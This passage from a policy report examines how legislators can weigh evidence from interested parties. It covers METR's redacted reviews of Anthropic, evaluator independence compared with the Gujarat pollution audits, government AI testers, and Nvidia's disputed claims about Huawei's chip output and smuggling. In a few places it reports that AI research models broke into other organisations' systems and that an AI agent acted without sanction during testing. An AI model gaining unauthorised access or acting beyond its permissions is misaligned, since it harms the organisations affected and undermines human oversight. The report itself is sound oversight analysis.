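METR's November study of Anthropic's progress relied heavily on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, but it also gives the company an excuse to hide bad news. Because a redaction may be legitimate, readers can't treat every one as an admission, just as they can't assume the worst when a developer reports no test results, since it might never have run the test.

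An official can learn from an evaluator's verdict without seeing the evidence, as patients do when a doctor reads a scan. Suppose a reliable evaluator would call 90% of low-risk models "low risk", but also 20% of high-risk ones. An official who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be low or high risk should be about 82% sure it is low risk after hearing that verdict. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the evaluator is too friendly to the company and would say "low risk" 90% of the time regardless of the model's actual risk. The official should then be only about 69% sure.

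Doubts about the evaluator weaken bad news much less than good news. If the same evaluator says "high risk", the official should be about 86% sure that the model is high risk, compared with 89% without those doubts. Friendly evaluators seldom criticise, so most criticism comes from reliable evaluators. Officials can therefore take METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence nearly at face value, while giving less weight to its agreement that the risk was low.

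A company's right to veto publication also makes favourable reviews less credible, because the company may have blocked critical ones. A critical review that is published anyway loses little credibility.

METR has made secret evidence more useful by describing what it can't show. In its November study, METR lists the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss, and it warns that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. A committee could ask it three further questions:

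- Did the withheld evidence make you more or less worried?
- What would you have concluded from the public evidence alone?
- Which withheld item would be most likely to change a sceptical reader's mind?

The answers wouldn't reveal trade secrets, and METR has already given some of them in its reviews. A government could also send a few technically trained officials to read the redacted material on the company's premises. They might not be able to publish it either, but the public would no longer depend on one evaluator's interpretation.

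### Why access is not enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make evaluators' results useful now that the main AI companies have promised them access. An evaluator can spend months inside a company without producing anything a legislator can rely on. To turn access into evidence, somebody has to state the claim being tested, choose a test that could contradict it, and report the result whether or not it favours the company.

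Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Even an honest evaluator with full access can be wrong if the available tests don't measure what matters.

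METR partly answered the objection in its June report, where it wrote that its study of four companies had shown how to assess a whole company at regular intervals. It considered this much more promising for judging misalignment than testing a single model on release. METR also identifies specific faults in its reviews, such as the miscounted survey answer, that another evaluator can check and the company can correct, though METR can't require it to.

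In "Who checks what AI can do?", published in *Science*, the security researcher Thorsten Holz writes that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that research models had broken into other organisations' systems. Holz credits them for reporting this, but points out that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

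Embedded evaluators can help most with verification, because they can compare a company's account with its logs. They can also help with discovery, sometimes by accident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in July and found three cases of unauthorised access. In August, while assembling transcripts that METR had requested, it found a fourth case in a set that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Without METR's request, the company might have continued to believe there were only three cases.

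Reproduction is harder because another laboratory can't repeat an experiment on a model it doesn't have, and evaluators who saw the original may not be able to publish enough detail. Anthropic argued in its October announcement that some information would help malicious users or competitors, so evaluators should see it and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise for dangerous details, but it is less convincing for ordinary commercial secrets if the public needs them to judge a serious risk.

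### Auditors in Gujarat

The strongest experimental evidence on who should choose and pay an outside evaluator comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Some plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the regulator, they randomly divided 473 plants between the existing system and a reformed one with four changes:

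- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but back-checks showed that 59% did. At least 52 of every 93 clean reports were therefore false. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the incentives explain the difference better than the auditors' characters do.

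Plants under the new system also polluted less, evidently because more truthful reports led them to expect consequences. Their emissions fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. A legislature that adopted only central payment might get a much smaller effect.

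In a separate experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same researchers doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants, but compliance improved only slightly. The extra inspections went to plants at random, while the regulator's ordinary inspections were better at finding extreme polluters. For AI, this suggests choosing a company's evaluators at random but letting them decide where to look.

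### How AI evaluators' terms compare

| | Gujarat's reformed audits | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Random draw | Anthropic, if METR agrees | Anthropic, if Accenture agrees |
| Who pays | Central pool | METR's own funders; Anthropic has supplied free use of its models | Anthropic |
| Who repeats the work | Independent engineers, on a random sample | No scheme announced | No scheme announced |
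| Reward for accuracy | Extra pay in the second year | Reputation | Reputation |
| Who receives the findings | The regulator | The public, after any redactions | No reporting standard yet |

Accenture's position is closest to that of the auditors in Gujarat under the old system. Anthropic named the consulting firm as an embedded evaluator in September, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

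A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture as a whole would pass the financial part of that test. Even if it received Anthropic's entire $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. But the money could matter a lot to the unit that does the evaluating, and a harsh report could disrupt a tool that Accenture's own staff rely on.

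METR does better on payment. OpenAI may be better placed for back-checks, because it has four assessors and could ask two of them to examine the same question without consulting each other. But the assessors' work may never overlap if each agrees its scope separately.

Outside evaluators could use back-checks on AI benchmark scores, such as Anthropic's 212. Suppose a company supplies 100 scores and the evaluators rerun ten chosen at random. If 20 of the 100 are false, they have about a 90% chance of catching at least one. If only five are false, the chance falls to about 42%. A small sample can therefore deter widespread falsification, but it can miss a few false scores, so the evaluators should also recheck the scores that a decision depends on.

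Funding a central pool would be much easier than finding enough qualified people with no recent ties to the companies. If an evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including equipment, the $73 million levy described earlier would pay for about 180 of them. With few organisations to choose from, a random draw might also give a company an evaluator that lacks the right skills. A regulator could start by drawing lots among the three or four evaluators best qualified for each question.

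The comparison with Gujarat has one serious weakness, because no instrument measures how misaligned a model is. Engineers in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions again and learn whether the auditor had told the truth, but a second AI evaluator who disagrees with the first may be wrong. Back-checks will therefore work better for claims such as "the model passed this test" than for "the overall risk is low".

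### Governments as testers

A government laboratory avoids the problem of a company paying its own evaluator, but governments also have a stake in the results. Ministers may want a domestic company's model on sale quickly, want to use it for defence, or want a damaging finding about a company that has criticised them.

The United States has a testing centre within the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November 2026, described concerns about the centre's independence. The AP's sources said that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

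This doesn't show that anyone changed a test result. A president's staff also have legitimate reasons to want early warning of a dangerous model. But an informal reporting line gives political staff a chance to influence findings without leaving much of a record. Congress could require the centre to log its contacts with the White House about each model and to keep dated drafts of each evaluation. An inspector general could then compare the drafts written before and after each contact.

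Officials should ask outside evaluators about money, data, publication and careers, just as they should ask academics. Many government evaluators may want jobs at the companies whose models they test.

Testers can also have their own mistakes to explain. Anthropic notes that Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. The institute's published account describes the incident as unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent. By publishing the account, the institute gave outsiders a reason to trust it, since a government body that feared for its budget might have kept quiet.

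The European Commission has legal powers that METR lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate serious risks across the EU, or to judge compliance when the company hasn't supplied enough information. It can demand access to the model through an interface or source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2026 it has also been able to restrict a model's sale and fine companies that refuse access.

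These powers are weaker for models that have never been released. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and a developer could argue that this covers its internal experiments. The Commission also has interests of its own. It may want to show that its law works, help European developers or avoid a trade dispute with the United States. Independent experts reduce that problem only if they can publish findings the Commission dislikes.

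Since the American and European governments have different interests, their agreement about a model would be more informative than either verdict alone. Each would need to test the same fixed version before seeing the other's results. If CAISSI cleared a model and the Commission's experts did not, a committee could ask both which tests they ran, what access they had and which safeguards were on.

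## A full case: claims about Huawei's output and smuggled Nvidia chips

AI developers can let outsiders read their logs, but American officials cannot inspect the factories that make AI chips for the Chinese company Huawei or search China's data centres for smuggled hardware. Officials have had to rely partly on what Nvidia tells them about Huawei's output and chip smuggling.

Since October 2022 the United States has banned sales of its most powerful AI chips to China, to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the policy can succeed only if the government prevents large-scale smuggling and Huawei doesn't become a viable alternative to Nvidia. Nvidia has money at stake in both questions. If Huawei can already supply the world, the controls only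 give it Nvidia's customers, which is an argument for letting Nvidia sell to China. If nobody is smuggling chips, Congress has less reason to make Nvidia track its chips or turn buyers away. China accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia told investors in its latest annual filing that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market.

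### Nvidia's report on Huawei

In 2025 Nvidia gave the US government a report warning that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand", according to The Wire China, which reviewed a copy. Nvidia based this on Huawei's stockpile of chips and on growing capacity at SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that produces Huawei's designs. It gave no date and didn't mention that Huawei's chips are weaker than its own. That December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip that US export controls had covered. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied in person, so the report's influence on the decision is hard to judge.

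Nvidia estimated that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025. Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, whose department runs the export controls, gave Congress an estimate that Huawei could make just 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Outside estimates are closer to Nvidia's. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 805,000 (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025), and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000.

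| Source | Huawei AI chips in 2025 | Approximate share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,000,000 | 6.6% |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 5.3% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 5.3% |
| Commerce Department | 200,000 | 1.3% |

The last column scales up or down from a calculation by McGuire, a former official who helped design the controls. He assumed Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025, so 800,000 Huawei chips would be about 18% of that number. But the average Nvidia chip was far more powerful than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best at the time. After adjusting for this, McGuire put Huawei's computing power at 5.3% of Nvidia's, which implies that the average Nvidia chip was about 3.4 times as powerful as a 910C.

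Nvidia's claim therefore fails even on its own figures. A million Huawei chips would provide about 7% of the computing power that Nvidia alone produced, which is far below global demand. A legislator didn't need to work out whether the right count was 200,000 or 1 million, because the conclusion is the same for both.

Huawei hasn't caught up since. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips and Nvidia's at 5.9 million. In computing power, Huawei's chips equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which first shipped in 2022, and Nvidia's equal 23 million, so Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, it reaches only 6%. These comparisons use the chips' rated performance, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider. The Wire China cites Epoch AI figures that put Huawei's share of all AI chips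 sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 at 6% by number and about 3% by computing power.

On the number of chips, however, Nvidia came closer to the outside estimates than the Commerce Department did, despite the company's stake in the answer. Nvidia's figure was about 25% too high by those estimates, and the department's was 75% too low. The department has a stake too, since a low figure suggested that its controls were working, although Kessler also warned Congress against a false sense of security.

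The estimates may differ partly because they use different definitions. About a week before Kessler spoke, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also said about 200,000, but for China's advanced chips in general, including those in smartphones, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). The SemiAnalysis figure includes chips whose silicon came from TSMC in Taiwan. If the department was counting only what Chinese factories could make, the two numbers measure different things. Patel and colleagues still considered 200,000 far too low. A committee could have asked both sides to define "make" before comparing their answers.

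The outside estimates also support each other less than they seem to. Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates for Huawei, so its figure of 800,000 isn't an independent count. What a figure refers to can also change as people repeat it. McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis expected 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but the SemiAnalysis article gives a very similar range for the number of chips that Chinese-made memory could support in 2026.

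### An insider with little inside information

Nvidia's report cited think tanks, consultancies, banks and a news agency, including SemiAnalysis, Bernstein and Morgan Stanley, but contained no new modelling of what Huawei could do. Officials could have read most of this material without Nvidia's help, and the company's name on the cover made the figures seem more authoritative than they were.

Nvidia probably has useful private information. It knows which Chinese customers cancelled orders and the reasons they gave, and its engineers have presumably examined Huawei's chips. An official could have asked for that evidence, and asked Nvidia to mark every figure in the report that came from its own records. If Nvidia marked none, the official could have treated the report as a literature review by an interested party.

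Nvidia misled more through its selection of facts than through its numbers. For 2024, it estimated sales of 200,000 to 450,000 Huawei chips, below SemiAnalysis's estimate of 507,000. Nvidia exaggerated when it went from "Huawei makes many chips" to "Huawei could supply the world", and checking the footnotes wouldn't have exposed this.

### Estimating output from wafers

Since outsiders can't count Huawei's chips directly, they estimate how many its suppliers can make. A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a round silicon wafer and cuts them into rectangles called dies. Each Ascend 910C contains two large dies, so

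chips per month = wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield ÷ 2 × packaging yield

Yield is the share of dies that work, and packaging yield is the share of chips that survive assembly.

Epoch AI gives the area of each 910C die as about 665 square millimetres. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has room for about 106 dies of that area, but rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle. A common approximation, for a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, subtracts the ones lost at the edge:

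dies per wafer ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A) ≈ 106 − 26 = 80

Suppose SMIC uses 5,000 wafers a month for the 910C, about a ninth of the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues estimated as its total advanced capacity at the end of 2025. Suppose also that 80% of chips survive packaging, as Epoch AI assumes.

| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Chips per month | Chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 14 | 29,000 | 350,000 |
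| 30% | 24 | 48,000 | 580,000 |
| 50% | 40 | 80,000 | 960,000 |

The same factory could be making 350,000 chips a year or nearly a million, depending on its yield, which SMIC keeps secret. Large dies make the problem worse because each is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI uses the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, only about 18% of 910C dies, which measure 665 square millimetres, would work (0.7 raised to the power 665/137).

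The middle row is close to the 50,000 chips a month that Nvidia's report gave for SMIC. The match doesn't confirm that figure, because the 5,000-wafer input is invented, and someone free to choose both the number of wafers and the yield can get almost any answer. An official who receives such an estimate should ask for the inputs and for the results at the highest and lowest plausible yields.

The supply of memory, as well as dies, limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the dies. Patel and colleagues counted 13 million stacks that China had obtained from abroad, enough for about 1.6 million chips. They expected China's main memory maker to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They concluded that without more foreign memory Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in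 2025.

That forecast now looks wrong, since Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is nearly double its estimate for 2025. Half of the 1.5 million chips are a new model that apparently uses slower, easily available memory. Patel and colleagues had considered this memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed the chip for a stage of the work that depends less on memory speed. Outsiders who don't share Nvidia's stake can still miss how a company will get around a shortage, so an official should ask them which substitute would make their estimate wrong.

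### Why Huawei went to TSMC

Nvidia's report also cited Reuters' reporting that Huawei had stockpiled 2 to 3 million AI chips made by TSMC. Huawei had obtained them through another Chinese company, Sophgo, in violation of US export controls. Nvidia saw the stockpile as a sign of Huawei's strength, but the independent researcher Lennart Heim drew the opposite conclusion. He asked The Wire China why Huawei would have turned to TSMC if it could make so many chips itself.

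Heim's inference is reasonable, since a company with plenty of good chips at home would have had little reason to run an illegal purchasing scheme abroad. But Huawei might have done so anyway if TSMC's chips were better or cheaper. The purchases also date from 2023 and 2024, so they are better evidence that SMIC couldn't meet Huawei's needs then than that it can't in 2026.

Huawei's more recent decision to shrink each die in its 2026 chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this because it now depends more on SMIC, where large dies too often come out defective. Companies rarely announce a weaker new chip unless they have to, and according to McGuire, Huawei's own published plans show the 2026 chips with less processing power than the 910C.

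The stockpile may also be smaller than it sounds. Patel and colleagues describe it as more than 2.9 million dies, and each 910C uses two. If Reuters' 2 to 3 million "chips" are these dies, they are enough for at most about 1.5 million 910Cs. Heim expects American companies to produce more than 60 million chips of the 910C's power between January 2025 and the end of 2026, so even 3 million complete chips would be less than 5% of that total.

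Nvidia declined to comment on its report, but its spokesperson told The Wire China that the ability of China's industry to "yield and scale competitive AI systems is a fact", and pointed to leading Chinese models optimised for Chinese hardware. That is evidence that Huawei's chips work, but it doesn't show how many Huawei can make, which was the question. Heim thinks there are good arguments against the controls, such as the incentive they give Chinese companies to catch up, but complains that Nvidia used technical terms to confuse people instead of making those arguments.

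### What Nvidia said about smuggling

Nvidia's second claim was about the smuggling of its own chips. On 30 April 2025 Anthropic called for tighter export controls and wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed them "alongside live lobsters". *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Nvidia's reply that nobody was smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in these ways. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI. Anthropic answered that national security mattered more than any company's interest and that smuggling was well documented.

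Each company had picked the example that suited it. News reports from 2022 and 2023 had described customs seizures of both kinds, but the seized goods were ordinary processors and graphics cards. Nvidia's answer was about complete AI systems, which are too big to hide under a coat but can be smuggled in a shipping container with false papers.

Just over two weeks later, Huang made the claim that senators would later ask about.

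| Date | What Nvidia said | What had happened or was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2025 | Huang: "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" | Singapore was already investigating. US prosecutors later alleged that smugglers had sent 400 Nvidia chips to China by January 2025 |
| 20 November 2025 | Huang says there is "no diversion of chips overseas", according to the title of a Bloomberg video | On the same day the US Justice Department announced arrests over chips sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand |
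| 30 April 2026 | Huang: Nvidia's market share in China has "dropped to zero" | In March prosecutors had charged a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips |
| 3 December 2026 | Huang: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" | Several defendants had pleaded guilty |

Huang gave two reasons for the first statement. *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) quotes him as saying that Nvidia's latest system weighs nearly two tons, "so you're not going to be putting that in your pocket". He added that buyers know the rules and monitor themselves. The first reason covers only the newest and largest product, but smugglers could also trade in older chips that buyers install one at a time. The second assumes that the buyers are honest, which was in question.

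The statement about market share could be literally true while smuggling continued, because a company's share normally counts what it sells, and a smuggler in Malaysia is not recorded as a Chinese customer. As with the film producer's answer about his Swiss bank account, the questioner had to notice what the statement left out and ask about it.

### What prosecutors allege

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five prosecutions with 14 defendants, some of whom have pleaded guilty. One court has excluded key evidence, and most of what follows is still only alleged.

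- In Florida, prosecutors say two men set up a fake property company that bought Nvidia chips and shipped them to China through Malaysia and Thailand.
- In Texas, they say workers at a warehouse removed Nvidia's labels and stuck on those of a brand that didn't exist.
- In New York, they accuse Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw of a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.
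- In Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). They allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China.

The last case involves the generation of chips that Huang had said were too large to smuggle easily, but these servers are much smaller than the two-ton system he described.

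The Supermicro indictment also describes how an inspection can miss smuggling. In August 2025 the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site. Prosecutors say the inspectors saw non-working dummies because the real servers had already gone to China. They also describe a recording from that December of people using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. One man in the recording, a Taiwanese broker, pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and must testify if prosecutors ask him to.

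Company checks sometimes work. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three people who allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million with false paperwork from Thailand. One supplier's controls stopped the purchase. When one of the three drafted a sales pitch, another allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." People who hide the link to China this way won't leave evidence of it in the seller's ordinary files.

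### "No evidence" and "we looked and found none"

An official can learn more from "no evidence" when the search was more likely to find smuggling if it was happening. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that smugglers are moving large numbers of chips, and that a search never raises a false alarm.

| What the company did | Chance of detecting large-scale smuggling | Official's estimate after "no evidence" |
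|---|---|---|
| Didn't look | 0% | 50% |
| Read its own sales records | 10% | 47% |
| Inspected sites, but smugglers fooled half the inspections | 40% | 38% |
| Inspected sites thoroughly | 80% | 17% |

The percentages in the middle column are invented, but whatever the true ones are, a company that hasn't looked for evidence can sincerely say it has "no evidence", and that answer gives the official no useful information.

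Export law gives companies mixed incentives to check for smuggling. Some offences depend on what the seller knew, so a seller can benefit from not knowing. The Commerce Department tries to remove this advantage through its guidance. A seller that goes ahead with a sale despite unexplained warning signs risks being treated as if it had known, and deliberately avoiding evidence of a violation can increase the penalty.

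On 1 June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and the chair of its audit committee (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She asked what "records, documents, or data" the audit committee had received to support the executives' claims of "no evidence", and whether anyone independent had evaluated the company's export compliance. She set a deadline of 18 June. These are good questions because any specific answer would be checkable, and a refusal to answer would also be informative.

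Nvidia has mostly described deterrents in its public statements. A spokesperson told Gerut that diversion was "a recipe for failure" because Nvidia doesn't support smuggled systems, and that the company's checks had led to prosecutions. The statement about prosecutions is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that no evidence existed, unless all of the evidence appeared after he spoke.

In December, House members questioned Huang on the 1st and Teter on the 2nd, behind closed doors, about who at Nvidia had been responsible for looking. According to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026), Representative Gregory Meeks said that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge, and that Teter had answered that "it really wasn't him". The committee's Republican chairman raised similar concerns. This is the legislators' account, and both political parties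 gain by appearing tough on China. If it is accurate, "no evidence" meant something close to the first row of the table. Interviewing the two men separately exposed the contradiction, even though they work for the same company and have similar interests.

### What Nvidia's critics stand to gain

Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, and its evidence on smuggling is mostly second-hand. Those are reasons to check its figures. But even if both companies' accusations about motive are true, they don't establish how many chips have reached China.

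Short-sellers, who bet that a share price will fall, have an even more direct interest. Warren's letter cites Culper Research, a short-seller that alleged in May 2026 that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue from computing products in its 2026 fiscal year. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's total computing revenue at $111 billion for the first three quarters alone, so Culper's claim implies more than $22 billion from China. The largest American criminal cases involve far less, about $3 billion of equipment in total, and not all of it reached China: $2.5 billion in the Supermicro scheme, $300 million of servers in the case reported in Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*, and $160 million of chips in another case.

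The gap doesn't show that Culper is wrong, because prosecutors catch only some smugglers. But Culper's figure also includes sales through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, some of which may have been legal. The export controls allowed Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips in other countries, so a chip in a Malaysian data centre with a Chinese customer is "driven by China" even if nobody smuggled it. A legislator should ask Culper to split its figure into illegal shipments, legal rentals and legal sales, because only the illegal shipments are diversion. Culper profits from a fall in Nvidia's share price whichever category the money belongs in.

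Several of the experts who criticised Nvidia's Huawei report support export controls, and McGuire helped write them. His calculation is still easy to trust because he published his assumptions and doubled the usual estimates of Huawei's output, a choice that favours Nvidia's argument.

### When the government requires answers

Officials can sometimes press companies for information instead of waiting for them to volunteer it. In September 2021, during a global chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked chip makers, distributors and users for data on inventories, orders and delays. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she would compel companies to answer if they didn't cooperate. More than 150 replied, including nearly every major chipmaker, although some Asian manufacturers withheld customer details.

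The department published the results in January 2022. Until then, makers and buyers had blamed each other for the shortage, and officials had suspected hoarding. The survey found that the typical user of chips had held 40 days' supply of key products in 2019 but less than five days' supply in 2021. A few companies might still have been hoarding, but most buyers had very little stock. The survey worked partly because the department asked makers and buyers similar questions, so it could compare accounts from parties with opposing interests without holding a hearing.

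In January 2024 the department went further and began a compulsory survey on the use of older types of Chinese-made chips under the Defense Production Act. Refusing to answer can bring a fine or up to a year in prison. Those penalties can overcome a company's reluctance to share what it knows, but they don't help if the company never kept the records. About half of the companies couldn't say whether their products contained Chinese-made chips.

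A similar survey could address smuggling. The department could require Nvidia, server makers and distributors to list the serial numbers of advanced chips, the buyer of each and the last place anyone confirmed it was running. Comparing the lists would show which chips had disappeared between one company and the next. That would give inspectors a place to start, though it wouldn't prove the chips were in China. The survey would be much less useful for measuring Huawei's output, because Huawei and SMIC don't have to answer an American questionnaire, though suppliers of memory and factory equipment might have to.

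### Which methods would have caught the errors

Most of the mistakes in this case would have been cheap to catch. The costs below are rough guesses.

| Claim | What would have exposed the problem | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei can satisfy global demand | Asking "by when?" and converting chips to computing power | One analyst for a day |
| Nvidia's figures on Huawei reflect an insider's knowledge | Asking which figures came from its own records | One letter |
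| Huawei can make only 200,000 chips | Agreeing on a definition, then scoring the forecast at the end of the year | A few days' work and a six-month wait |
| There is no evidence of diversion | Asking who looked, where and how; then a compulsory survey | One letter; then months of work for officials and companies |
| 2,107 servers are at the buyer's site | Switching on a random sample and reading the chips' electronic serial numbers | A few days for a small team |

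The last check can work with a small sample of servers. If one in ten were a dummy, an inspector who tested 45 at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one dummy. The inspector would read the number from the chip itself, so new stickers wouldn't help the smugglers. The inspector would have to choose the sample, arrive without much warning and come back later, since a buyer could ship the servers the next day. Software that reports a chip's location might reduce the need for visits, but Patel and colleagues think such tracking is easy to bypass.

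Inspecting many sites in several countries would take more people. The administration has requested $450 million in fiscal 2027 for the bureau that enforces export controls, which would double its enforcement workforce. Nvidia took in about that much from computing products every 27 hours in the first three quarters of its 2026 fiscal year. Stricter checks would also delay honest buyers, and a survey of serial numbers would collect commercial secrets that the government would have to protect.

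Adversarial collaboration would have helped less. Nvidia and its critics could have agreed on how to convert Huawei's chip output into computing power, but the smugglers had the best evidence about smuggling. Academic research and forecasting records have the same limitation. To learn about hidden shipments, officials needed inspectors, customs data and defendants willing to talk.

By December 2026 Nvidia had abandoned the second claim. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath on December 3 that he believed smuggling was happening, which he had not acknowledged before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports, and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. His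 admission deserves more weight than his assurance of compliance because it goes against his company's interest, though after several guilty pleas it was less damaging to him than it would have been in May 2025.

Senators also asked Huang about a stake that officials hadn't known about, his undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer whose purchases had drawn questions about smuggling (full exchange in Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The relationship shows why a committee should ask witnesses about personal ties to customers as well as about shares, though it doesn't prove that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

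Nvidia has announced a board committee on national security and export compliance and is preparing to appoint a chief compliance officer, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). In November the Commerce Department said it would require licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Liaw is due in court in May 2027.

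Nobody has yet established how many chips smugglers have moved. The available figures range from about $3 billion in the criminal cases to the $22 billion or more that Culper's claim implies, and they don't measure the same thing. The Commerce Department could narrow that range with a compulsory survey. Senators can ask Lutnick for one on 17 December. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't come.
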